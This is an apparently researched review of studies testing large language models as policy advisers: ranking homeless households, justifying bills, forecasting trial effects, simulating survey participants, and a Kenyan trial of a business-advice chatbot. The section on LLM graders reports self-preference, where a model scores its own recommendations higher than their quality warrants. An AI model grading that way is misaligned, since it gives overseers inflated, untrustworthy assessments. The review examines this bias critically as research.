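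The team also simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the experts had disagreed. GPT-4.1's choices met the needs of the simulated homeless people slightly better. But an LLM had translated each policy into the rules those people followed, so the result depends on the LLM's assumptions about what the policy would do.

### Ranking people for scarce help

Choosing a policy is different from deciding which family gets a place in a housing programme. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on housing decisions, using 1,584 real assessments of homeless households in St. Louis. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek. Each model compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking. They ran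 the process twice for each model.

A model that applied a consistent standard would have produced nearly the same ranking both times. The researchers measured the similarity between the two rankings with a correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of household. The questions that most influenced the ranking changed from one run to the next, and people had left some of them blank.

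The models' rankings also correlated weakly with the two scoring systems used in St. Louis (between −0.20 and 0.22). These systems give points for signs of vulnerability, such as poor health or a long time without a home.

The researchers compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions by pairing households that had received intensive housing support with households that had not, and calculating how often each ranking put the supported household higher. Random guessing would score 50%. For single adults, the main scoring system scored 69%, the Llama model about 62% and the DeepSeek model about 52%. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 51% and 57%, including those from the official scores.

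The vulnerability scores and the caseworkers' decisions barely matched each other, and the models matched neither. Caseworkers can use their own judgement, and they can only offer a place that is free that day. In earlier work, researchers in the same group found that caseworkers sometimes passed over more vulnerable households in favour of others who gained more from intensive help. A model that followed the scores perfectly would not have matched those caseworkers' decisions, and might have done less good.

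The two models were small even by the standards of 2025, so their instability is weak evidence about today's best systems. In a simpler test with ten pairs of households, larger models, including GPT-4, mostly gave the same answer each time they were shown a pair. Their choices resembled those of members of the public, with no consistent priority from one pair to the next. An agency can check its own system for instability by running it twice on the same cases.

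### Routine laws and political choices

Legislators often want help explaining a bill, and explaining it well requires knowing why it was proposed. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six LLMs the contents of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official justification for each. Another LLM scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the real memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged more than 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

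The models did best on procedural changes and on laws that put European Union directives into effect, which tend to follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on proposals with a particular political history, such as one that set aside money for a specific religious institution, where they gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also better at identifying the right kinds of argument than at reproducing the details, and it sometimes invented article numbers or dates.

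These scores measure how well a model can reproduce a government's or legislator's case for a bill. An official memorandum is written to justify passing a law, so a close match is not evidence that the law will work, or even that its stated reasons are the real ones. The memoranda are on public websites, so some may have been in the models' training data.

Deciding when to act on an imperfect plan is a harder kind of political judgement. In *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, an opinion article for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turobov (2025) describes a test on Britain's scheme to compensate people infected by contaminated blood. Turobov gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the background, the proposals and the criticisms, and asked it to respond as if it served on a senior political committee. The model advised against adopting the regulations and recommended sending them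 back for revision, with a timetable, a budget, an impact assessment and a check on administrative capacity.

Turobov considers the model's answer outside the range of sensible political decisions because it treated a moral obligation as a matter of procedure. The individual requests were reasonable, and Kenya's contract-teacher programme needed a check on administrative capacity. But people who had already waited decades, many of them ill, would have had to wait longer while the government complied. A single answer from a 2024 model is only an illustration, and Turobov did not give the same papers to a human committee. Still, it shows how sensible checks can lead to a poor decision if nobody weighs the harm caused by delay.

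### When an LLM marks the advice

Expert reviewers are expensive, so Ke and colleagues limited their study to ten papers. Many researchers now use an LLM as the reviewer instead, as Lucau and Voicu did. Offices may likewise be tempted to ask a chatbot to review a memo it wrote.

One risk is self-preference, where an LLM rates its own writing higher than it deserves. Lucau and Voicu cite research from 2024 that found this bias, and Edwards and colleagues report signs of it in policy advice. They had GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and a Llama model write recommendations and then mark one another's. They conclude that GPT-4o and Command R+ tended to score their own work higher.

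Their detailed results are less clear. When the models wrote without an example, GPT-4o gave its own recommendations an average of 2.35 out of 3 and Command R+'s 2.32. The other two graders also ranked GPT-4o's recommendations first, so these may simply have been better. With one example, GPT-4o scored Command R+'s recommendations higher than its own, by 2.34 to 2.14.

To establish that an LLM favours its own work, researchers need people to rate the same texts without knowing who wrote them, because the LLM's high ratings could reflect quality. If an LLM rates its own memos 0.5 points above a rival's and experts rate them 0.2 points above, then 0.2 points of the gap probably reflect quality and the other 0.3 suggest bias.

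Using another company's model as the grader removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the two models may still have the same gaps. If neither has the information that the district records absences two weeks late, the grader will not detect its omission from the answer. Graders can also reward length. In the Romanian study, longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56), and the three best models' answers were roughly twice as long as the others'. This does not prove that the grader was biased, since longer answers may have contained more of the right arguments, but it makes the models' lead harder to interpret.

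Expert ratings are imperfect, but they remain a better check than automatic measures. None of the automatic measures that Edwards and colleagues tried, including the LLM graders, correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings.

### What agreement with experts can show

If a model usually recommends what experts would, it probably covers the standard options and rarely suggests anything absurd, which makes it useful for a first draft. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) compared GPT-4's ranking of local climate policies with one based on human judgements. It provisionally concluded that officials could use LLMs to build a starting model before collecting better data.

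The level of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts agree among themselves. A model that matches an expert half the time does at least as well as a second expert did in Barcelona. A model that matched one expert every time would have to copy that person's mistakes and preferences as well as their knowledge.

How closely an LLM agrees with experts also depends on which experts the researchers ask. In 1995, the World Bank's nutrition staff supported the Bangladesh project, but the finance ministry had doubts. A study that used the Bank's staff as its standard would have marked an LLM correct for endorsing the project. Only the later evaluation of children's growth could show that the ministry's doubts were justified.

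Experts can also be wrong as a group, as the guesses about nudges and the scores for research ideas showed. As with the proposals in TASTE, nobody carried out the competing recommendations, so these comparisons cannot show whether a model that disagreed with the experts was wrong or had noticed something they missed.

An expert's reasons are often more useful than the verdict because someone can check them. An official can check the claim that "the clinics have no refrigerator", for example, but can do little with "I would rank this third". For the same reason, the Chinese experts' written comments on cost and resistance are more informative than the ranking that put DeepSeek-R1 first.

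### Reading reports and reasoning about causes

Other researchers have used questions with known answers to test the skills that good advice requires. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at RAND asked LLM systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, designed to separate problems such as partial inaccuracy, lack of support and conflicting opinion. The systems were right between 48% and 54% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. They had some skill, but an official could not rely on them alone to check a memo's citations.

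In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21,000 questions about American and Chinese policies and used them to test 11 models. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, at 66%. All the models did better at applying policies to a situation than at recalling dates, terms and provisions. On Chinese policies, for example, GPT-4o scored 46% on recall and 70% on application. The two kinds of question had different formats, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the pattern is fairly encouraging, because a model with web search can look up a date.

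Causal reasoning is closer to the problem of judging whether a policy will work somewhere new. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on common statistical traps, including whether a result holds in another population. On the population questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 44%, and reached 51% when it could write code to analyse the data.

Across all the traps, o4-mini scored 61% when the question named the factor that could mislead it, such as patients' age, and 18% when the question only asked whether one thing caused another. With code, it scored 57% and 33%. Officials tend to ask questions that don't name the factor, because someone who already knew about the trap would need advice less.

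In one demonstration, the researchers gave three models data on a drink's health effects and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. Models could make the same mistake in favour of a programme with an appealing name.

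Someone also has to work out how to measure a policy's effect. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs descriptions of real policies and asked them to design a study to measure each one's effect. The main test used 74 papers published in 2025, so that the models were less likely to have seen them. GPT-5.1 did best, scoring 0.578 out of 1 for how closely its designs matched the published ones. GPT-4.1, released about seven months earlier, scored 0.456.

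GPT-5.1 chose the same statistical method as the published study only 49% of the time. In 42 of the 74 papers, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that did not. A model that always chose this method would have matched the published study in 57% of cases, and no model working alone did that well. However, a different method may also be valid, since researchers can often study the same policy in several ways.

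Shi and colleagues improved the results by dividing the work among several copies of a model. One proposed a theory of how the policy worked, another chose a method, others looked for data and ran the analysis on invented numbers, and a critic sent back designs that failed. GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.665, and four other models now chose the published method more than 60% of the time. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and their successors would probably score higher. A perfect score would show only that a model could design the study, and a government would still have to run it.

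## Tests of whether AI can predict what a policy will do

An LLM that can help design a study might also be able to forecast its result, which would give a government some idea of a programme's effect before spending money on it. Some researchers test this by asking an LLM how large an effect will be. Others have it answer as each participant would, with and without the programme, and calculate the effect from the simulated answers. The direct forecasts have been considerably more accurate so far, but they come from newer models.

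### Forecasts made before the results came out

The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026). Economists often register a trial publicly before they have its results, and many add a detailed plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Vivalt gave these documents to six LLMs, asked them to forecast the treatment effects, and compared the forecasts with what the researchers later reported.

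An LLM that has already read a result can repeat it instead of predicting it. Vivalt therefore tested the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only on papers whose findings became public from May 2026 onwards, after its knowledge cut-off at the end of April. The models could not search the web. Vivalt also excluded papers whose authors had revealed any finding earlier, for example in a seminar abstract, and asked the models to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in the remaining papers, though they recognised some results from the excluded ones.

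One LLM wrote the questions from the plans, without access to the results, and another checked them. A question might ask by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
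| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |
| No effect | not reported | not reported | 0.040 |

The second and third rows are benchmarks that require no knowledge of the programme. The last column squares each error before averaging, so large misses get extra weight. On that measure, GPT-6 Astra's error was about 40% lower than the better benchmark's.

In the earlier attendance example, the median error would be about half a day per pupil and the average error about a day. The texts lowered absences by only a day, so a prediction with an average error could make their benefit look twice as large or close to zero.

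The average error is nearly twice the median because some forecasts were far off. A few papers account for much of the squared error, although removing any one of them leaves the overall figure between 0.018 and 0.022. An official considering a single programme needs to know whether its forecast is likely to be badly wrong.

The models' uncertainty ranges gave some warning of this. Each forecast came with a range that was supposed to contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was 65%. Errors also tended to be larger where the range was wider. Coverage near 80% doesn't guarantee this, because a model could reach 80% overall with ranges that were too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones.

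Two of the 21 papers supplied 594 of the 862 questions. One was about Brazilians who read professional news during the 2022 election, and the other was about discrimination in nursing-home admissions. Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper before combining them, so these two do not dominate that measure. Both papers' plans also contained pilot findings. The nursing-home plan, for example, reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in how homes responded. Among the papers whose plans had no pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 0.023 and the better benchmark's was 0.038, so the pilots do not explain its success.

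A careful adviser without AI would look up earlier studies of the same kind of programme rather than assume an average effect. To estimate how well that works, Vivalt took an older collection of development studies and predicted each study's result from the others on the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD. But effects in that collection were larger than in the newer papers, and after Vivalt rescaled them to match, GPT-6 Astra's remaining lead was small enough to be due to chance. The study did not include human forecasters.

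### Simulated participants in two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested the other approach on two trials that tried to increase COVID-19 vaccination. Synthetic participants are simulated human subjects whose answers or actions an LLM generates. In Sweden, researchers had offered some of 8,286 adults 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated and given others nudges, such as a quiz. In rural Ghana, villagers had watched a 45-second video with a health message, an offer of about $3, an offer of about $10, or none of these. Official records showed who was vaccinated.

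For each person, the LLM received a description of the trial, the person's characteristics and the treatment they were given, and returned a probability that they would get vaccinated. Comparing these probabilities between groups gives a forecast of the treatment effect. Batistoni and colleagues tried four ways of preparing the models:

1. They used the model as its developer had released it.
2. They trained it further on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys.
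3. They trained it on a pilot, which was a random fifth of the trial itself.
4. They trained it on the other studies and then on the pilot.

They scored the forecasts against a separate 60% of each trial, which the models had not seen. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in that 60%. The table shows four freely available models' predictions for the payment and the range of their typical errors across all treatments in each trial.

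| Preparation | Forecasts for the Swedish payment (points) | Typical error, Sweden (points) | Typical error, Ghana (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.2, 0.5, 5.7, 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Other studies | 45, 20, 8, −5 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Pilot | 1.6, 1.6, 2.5, 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Other studies, then pilot | 0.9, 0.9, 3.2, 4.1 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
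| No LLM, pilot's own estimate | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No LLM, forecast of no effect | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

The models trained on other studies made predictions for the same payment that ranged from a large benefit to harm. Part of the problem was that the training data recorded people's behaviour for only two cash payments. One payment raised vaccination by one point, and a labelling error made the other appear to reduce it by 14 points. The models were also far too sensitive to a treatment's wording. In three of the four models, the wording explained 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, while the treatments explained 0.2% of the variation in what people did.

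Training on the pilot made the forecasts much steadier because it adjusted the models until they reproduced the pilot's outcomes. The Swedish pilot had 1,657 people in six groups, or fewer than 280 per group on average, so luck could easily shift the difference between two groups by several percentage points. Vaccination was only 1.6 points higher in the paid group than in the control group, and the data don't show how much of that gap came from the payment and how much from who happened to be in each group. The models were trained to reproduce the whole gap, and they forecast that payment would raise vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

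Ghana's pilot was even less reliable because people in the same village tended to make the same choice about vaccination, and each group had only ten or eleven villages. The larger payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot but to raise it by 11.2 in the 60% of the trial used for scoring. Adding the remaining fifth of the trial to that 60% brought the effect down to about zero, so the benchmark was unreliable too. The prompts named each person's village, so the models mostly learned which pilot villages had high rates, which didn't help them predict vaccination in other villages. For those villages, models trained only on the pilot estimated the effect of the smaller payment at 1.8 to 6.6 points, compared with a measured effect of 13.3.

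The pilot-trained models still looked convincing. In more than 80% of cases, the vaccination rate they predicted for a group differed from the real one by no more than chance could explain. In Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot could also predict to some extent which individuals would get vaccinated, but a simple statistical formula using four survey answers about vaccines did almost as well.

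In Sweden, these models' forecasts of the effects were about as accurate as assuming that no treatment worked. The models may still have learned something about the treatments, because the human results were uncertain too. Even a forecaster who knew the true effects could, by chance, have had a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

Two models did well without specific training on the trials. GPT-4o estimated the Swedish payment's effect at 4.2 points, and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 ranked the treatments in Ghana correctly. Both models were released after the trials were published, so their training data may have included the results. However, OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish findings even though its public training data include the paper.

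In the Ghanaian trial, spreading the fieldwork across more villages would have improved the estimate more than any of the models did. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that measuring the same number of people across all the villages, instead of in only 45, would have cut the uncertainty in the estimate from human participants by 31% to 41%. The synthetic participants produced no detectable improvement.

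### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A simulation can closely reproduce people's answers and still get the effect of a message wrong. Suppose that average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 among people who see no message and 63 among those who do. One simulation gives 58 for both groups, so its answers are close but it misses the effect. Another gives 45 and 48, which are both 15 points too low, but it gets the 3-point effect exactly right. An office that could check only the answers would choose the first simulation.

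*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how often this matters in practice. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were given one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action (doing work that would get up to eight trees planted). Three LLMs simulated every participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views.

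The AI models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than two ordinary statistical models fitted to the real data. But their errors about treatment effects were about twice as large as the statistical models' errors, at around 9 points compared with just over 4. Across countries, how realistic an AI model's answers were had almost no relationship to how accurately it estimated the effects (a correlation of 0.10). Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

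Choosing a prompt for its realism could increase the error in predicted effects. When Li and Ji showed the models how six similar people had answered, all three gave their most realistic answers, but the error in predicted effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's forecasts of action, it rose from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt, which had the models reason from a person's values and beliefs before predicting an answer, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but an office that chose prompts by realism would not reliably have picked it.

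The models' errors were largest when predicting action. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly related to doing the work (a correlation of 0.11). Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39, and the reasoning prompt raised it to 0.75. The predictions seem to rest on the assumption that people who agree with a message will act on it. When Li and Ji reversed the arguments in three of the messages, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. When the models were told that behaviour changes less than attitudes, the forecast improved for one message and got worse for another.

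A government that tests its messages on simulated citizens may therefore learn more about what people will say than what they will do. Many policies, including the attendance programme, succeed only if people change their behaviour.

Giving a model more detail about each person improves its predictions less than one might expect. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) used each participant's answers to more than 500 questions to build a simulated double of that person, then compared the two across 19 new studies. The doubles' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with their participants' answers, and they were no more accurate than simulations based on 14 demographic facts. A full set of doubles estimated the average answer to a question about as well as a sample of ten real people. The study compared answers and did not measure treatment effects.

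Training on past experiments can make simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers in new studies 36% more closely. Li and Ji's results suggest checking separately whether its forecasts of effects also improved.

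Realism also varies between countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that LLMs made larger errors for poorer countries and those where fewer people use the internet, as the gaps in their training text would suggest. Li and Ji found no such consistent pattern in errors about effects. A ministry in a rich country therefore cannot assume that a simulation that describes its citizens well will also predict the effects of its policies well.

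### When a forecast of zero would also pass

Earlier results with GPT-4 gave researchers good reason to take simulation seriously. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies not yet public when its training ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

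GPT-4's main weakness was overestimating the size of effects. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology's economics school, notes in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice the real size. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reexamined 156 of GPT-4's predictions. Researchers often count a simulation as successful if its effect falls within a chosen margin of the human effect, after allowing for chance. But many real effects are small. If a message changes opinion by 0.05 SD and the margin is 0.20 SD, someone who always forecasts zero can also pass.

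With that margin, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 effects, while a constant forecast of zero would have passed on 72. But GPT-4 passed on 16 effects where zero would have failed. A simulation that ignored the treatments would have passed on fewer than two of these by luck, so GPT-4 did respond to what the messages contained. Its squared error was 10% lower than that of always forecasting zero. Shrinking its predictions by an amount calculated from the other studies increased that gap to 66%.

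Shao and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using an experiment in which some of the 4,003 American participants were told that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed how willing people were to speak out (0.007 SD). Sonnet's simulated people also barely changed (0.028 SD), so the model passed the test, but a forecast of no effect would have passed too.

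However, the message did change participants' beliefs about other Americans, by 0.351 SD, compared with only 0.065 SD in the simulation. Sonnet correctly predicted that people who had underestimated public support by more would adjust more, but it missed about four-fifths of the message's main effect. An official who checked only the final outcome would not have noticed this error. In the terms of the transport formula, the simulation got the last step right and an earlier one badly wrong, so there is little reason to trust it in a place where the last step works differently.

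### Simulated groups

Policies often depend on what people decide together, for example in a village meeting or a school committee. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which groups of five discussed a decision that depended on 30 facts. Human groups brought up 2.9 more facts on average when they had an AI facilitator. Sonnet's simulated groups brought up only 1.0 more, partly because they already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 without a facilitator, leaving little room for improvement. Another model predicted that the facilitator would make groups share fewer facts. A government that tested facilitators this way would underestimate their value.

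*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups that advise on foreign policy. The original experiments, on people, tested for well-known biases, such as taking more risk when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Some groups decided as equals and others advised a leader. The simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons, which supports using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people.

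The simulations were much less informative about who responds. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them (84%), but in all 91 neither showed a clear difference between people. Six differences appeared only among the humans and 11 only in the simulation, so the simulation would not have helped an agency direct a programme at the people most likely to benefit.

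They also tested whether adding simulated people could correct a human sample that overrepresented some kinds of respondent. This reduced the error in 41% of 120,000 trial runs, but on average it made the estimate less accurate.

### Why the results differ

Vivalt's results are encouraging and Batistoni and colleagues' are not, but the two studies differ in several ways at once.

One difference is that Vivalt's models forecast an effect directly and could account for most programmes having small effects. A simulation has to predict two groups' behaviour and subtract one from the other, so small errors can add up. If the real vaccination rates are 40% and 45%, and the simulation is 3 points too low for the first group and 3 too high for the second, the simulated effect will be 11 points instead of 5. Even so, GPT-4 did fairly well using simulation on survey experiments.

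The studies also used different models. Batistoni and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and some fairly small models, and had Qwen3 answer without reasoning. Li and Ji used small, cheap models and say that larger or newer ones might do better. Vivalt's models were much more recent and could reason at length. On the same 862 questions, the squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, 0.023 or 0.024 for four later models, and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5.5's results suggest that newer models can still misjudge effects when they simulate people, but those results come from only a few experiments. Nobody has tried both methods with the same current model on the same trials, so the failures of participants simulated by older models are not good evidence of what AI can do now.

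A third difference is what counts as a good forecast. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points, so the Swedish payment's effect of 4.7 points was roughly 0.1 SD, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's average error. The pilot-trained models' typical errors in Sweden were smaller, at 2.3 to 3.0 points, or about 0.05 to 0.06 SD. Errors of that size would be small in Vivalt's study, but most of the Swedish treatments did almost nothing, so a forecast of zero did as well. A typical effect in Vivalt's papers was about 0.2 SD, which left more room to improve on a forecast of zero. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be good at distinguishing programmes with large effects from those with small ones, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular programme's effect is 3 points or 5.

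High average accuracy can also hide consistent mistakes. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, asked an OpenAI model about 1,261 conclusions from 276 published field experiments. It chose the right direction 78% of the time, and found topics such as ethnicity and social norms especially difficult. When they repeated the questions, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking again would not have exposed those errors. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts also hardly change when someone repeats the question, but this doesn't show whether they are right.

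Finally, the tests measured different outcomes. GPT-4's best results came from surveys, in which people read a text and answered questions. Vivalt's papers include both surveys about breaking up large companies and studies of what people did. The headline figures combine the two, so it is hard to tell from them whether current models still have the weakness in predicting behaviour that Li and Ji found in older ones.

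### From a trial plan to an ordinary ministry

Even if GPT-6 Astra perfectly forecast every trial in Vivalt's study, a government would still need to know whether the programme it delivered would match the one in the plan. Vivalt did not record who delivered each programme, so the study has no count of those run by governments and no separate measure of forecast accuracy for them. Some of the 36 papers clearly concern public services, including one on Chicago's public schools and another, which supplied 14 of GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions, on rules against buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. But researchers or a charity may deliver the programme even when a trial takes place in a public school.

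Researchers run most trials that have detailed plans, and they usually choose a willing partner, train staff and check whether people follow the plan. An LLM that reads the plan can reasonably assume that most of what it describes will happen. In Kenya, an accurate forecast for the contract teachers managed by World Vision would have been far too high for those managed by the ministry.

Vivalt's selection of questions probably also excluded some programmes with delivery problems. About half of the 3,068 otherwise usable questions failed a check that the reported result matched the question. One reason for rejection was that the result concerned a substantially different intervention from the one planned. This is sensible in a test of forecasting, because a forecast shouldn't be marked wrong when the researchers studied something else. But an official cannot discard a forecast because the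 ministry dropped the training or changed the contract. Programmes that collapse before anyone measures a result are also unlikely to appear in a collection of finished papers.

The forecasts may also depend on how detailed the plans are. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer plans, although the pattern varied between models. A mayor's office that asks whether texting parents will improve attendance gives an LLM far less detail. The office might not yet know who will send the messages or what will happen when a phone number is wrong.

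Researchers' trials can also have delivery problems, however. Vivalt's set includes the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which the typical pupil ignored the tutor most of the time. Vivalt removed the figures on actual use from the plan before asking for forecasts, so the models had to estimate how much pupils would use it. An LLM might predict late salaries or a hostile union equally well if given a description of the ministry, but the existing tests don't show whether it can.

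A trial like Kenya's could settle much of this question. Before it began, researchers would give an LLM the plan and a description of both organisations, and record separate forecasts for the charity's schools and the ministry's schools. If the LLM predicted similar gains in both but only the charity's schools improved, this would show that it could predict the programme's effects under the charity but not under the ministry.

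## Field trials of AI advice

Several research teams have given people AI advice, left them free to follow or ignore it, and then measured what happened to their businesses or patients. None of them tested an AI-designed policy that a government had adopted, though one tested a simpler algorithm inside a tax authority.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafes. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Half the owners got free access on WhatsApp to an assistant that answered their questions, built on GPT-4, then a new model. The other half got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo because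 people rarely use such guides.

To make the advice suit Kenya, Otis and colleagues spent months on the assistant's instructions and asked Kenyan business owners for comments. The assistant was supposed to find out about the business, offer three to five practical suggestions, and avoid costly or high-tech ones. It would point an owner who needed money to relatives and informal savings groups instead of venture capital. The researchers also warned owners that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to use.

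The researchers surveyed the owners seven times between May and November 2023, three times before the assistant was available and four times in roughly the two months afterwards. The main outcome combined the owners' self-reported weekly and monthly revenue and profit.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. In a 2024 working paper on the trial, Otis and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.05 SD, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16. That range includes a modest benefit, about as large as business training usually produces.

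However, the average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare businesses whose performance before the trial was above the median with those below it. In the published version, access to the assistant lowered revenue and profit by nearly 10% among the weaker businesses and may have raised them by more than 15% among the stronger ones. (The loss was about 8% in the 2024 working paper.) After a correction for running several tests, the loss and the gap between the two groups are significant at the 5% level, but the gain is not.

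An agency that looked only at the average would conclude that the assistant was harmless. If it then offered the assistant to struggling businesses, an obvious group to choose for cheap advice, it would probably make them poorer.

### Similar advice, different choices

The two groups differed much less in what they asked than in what they did next. The table's first three rows describe owners who used the assistant, and the last two compare owners who had access to it with similar owners who did not.

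| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages sent | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Median number of suggestions received | 15 | 15 |
| Average words per answer | 168 | 166 |
| Change in share reporting discounts or advertising | +11.9 points | −4.5 points |
| Change in share who mentioned the assistant when describing their business changes | +1.8 points | +10.3 points |

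The −4.5 and +1.8 could easily be due to chance, but the other two changes are statistically significant. Owners of weak and strong businesses also asked about similar topics. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong, and it was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common answer.

Every owner received both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices, and more specific ones. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes what the stronger owners chose. An internet cafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner bought a popular new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising.

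A price cut can sharply reduce a small shop's profit. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, making 20 on each sale. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes only 10 on each sale and has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Advice to offer discounts is therefore sound only if customers would respond that strongly, and it is bad for a shop whose customers would have bought the item anyway.

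This explanation is plausible but less certain than the result it explains. The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, not the suggestions that owners followed, so they cannot show that discounts caused the losses. Discounts and advertising are also not always a sign of trouble, since among owners without the assistant, 55% of the stronger businesses reported using them, compared with 41% of the weaker ones. These tactics may have hurt only the businesses they did not suit, but the owners' short descriptions of their changes are not enough to establish that.

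Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation for why the weaker owners did worse. In a February 2024 draft, they concluded from the chat logs that these owners had asked for help with harder tasks. In later versions, based on the same trial, they found no meaningful difference between the questions that weaker and stronger owners asked. They tested seven possible explanations that they had registered in advance, such as better management or use of time, and found no clear change in any of them after correcting for multiple tests.

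The estimated gap between the groups has also shrunk, from 0.27 SD in the 2024 drafts to nearly 0.25 in another version and just over 0.20 in the published one. Subgroup results are generally less certain than averages, and each half of this trial contained only about 320 businesses, so a few unusually high incomes could shift the estimate. The gap runs in the same direction in every version, and the advance registration makes it less likely that the researchers found the pattern by looking at many groups.

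GPT-4 is now more than three years old. A current model with access to a shop's accounts might notice that the shop could not afford a discount. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person and is "just a few tweaks away" from helping nearly everyone. He also mentioned some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. New trials may show whether this optimism is justified, but the two described here have no results yet. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial with business owners in Kampala, and the World Bank has registered another, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026).

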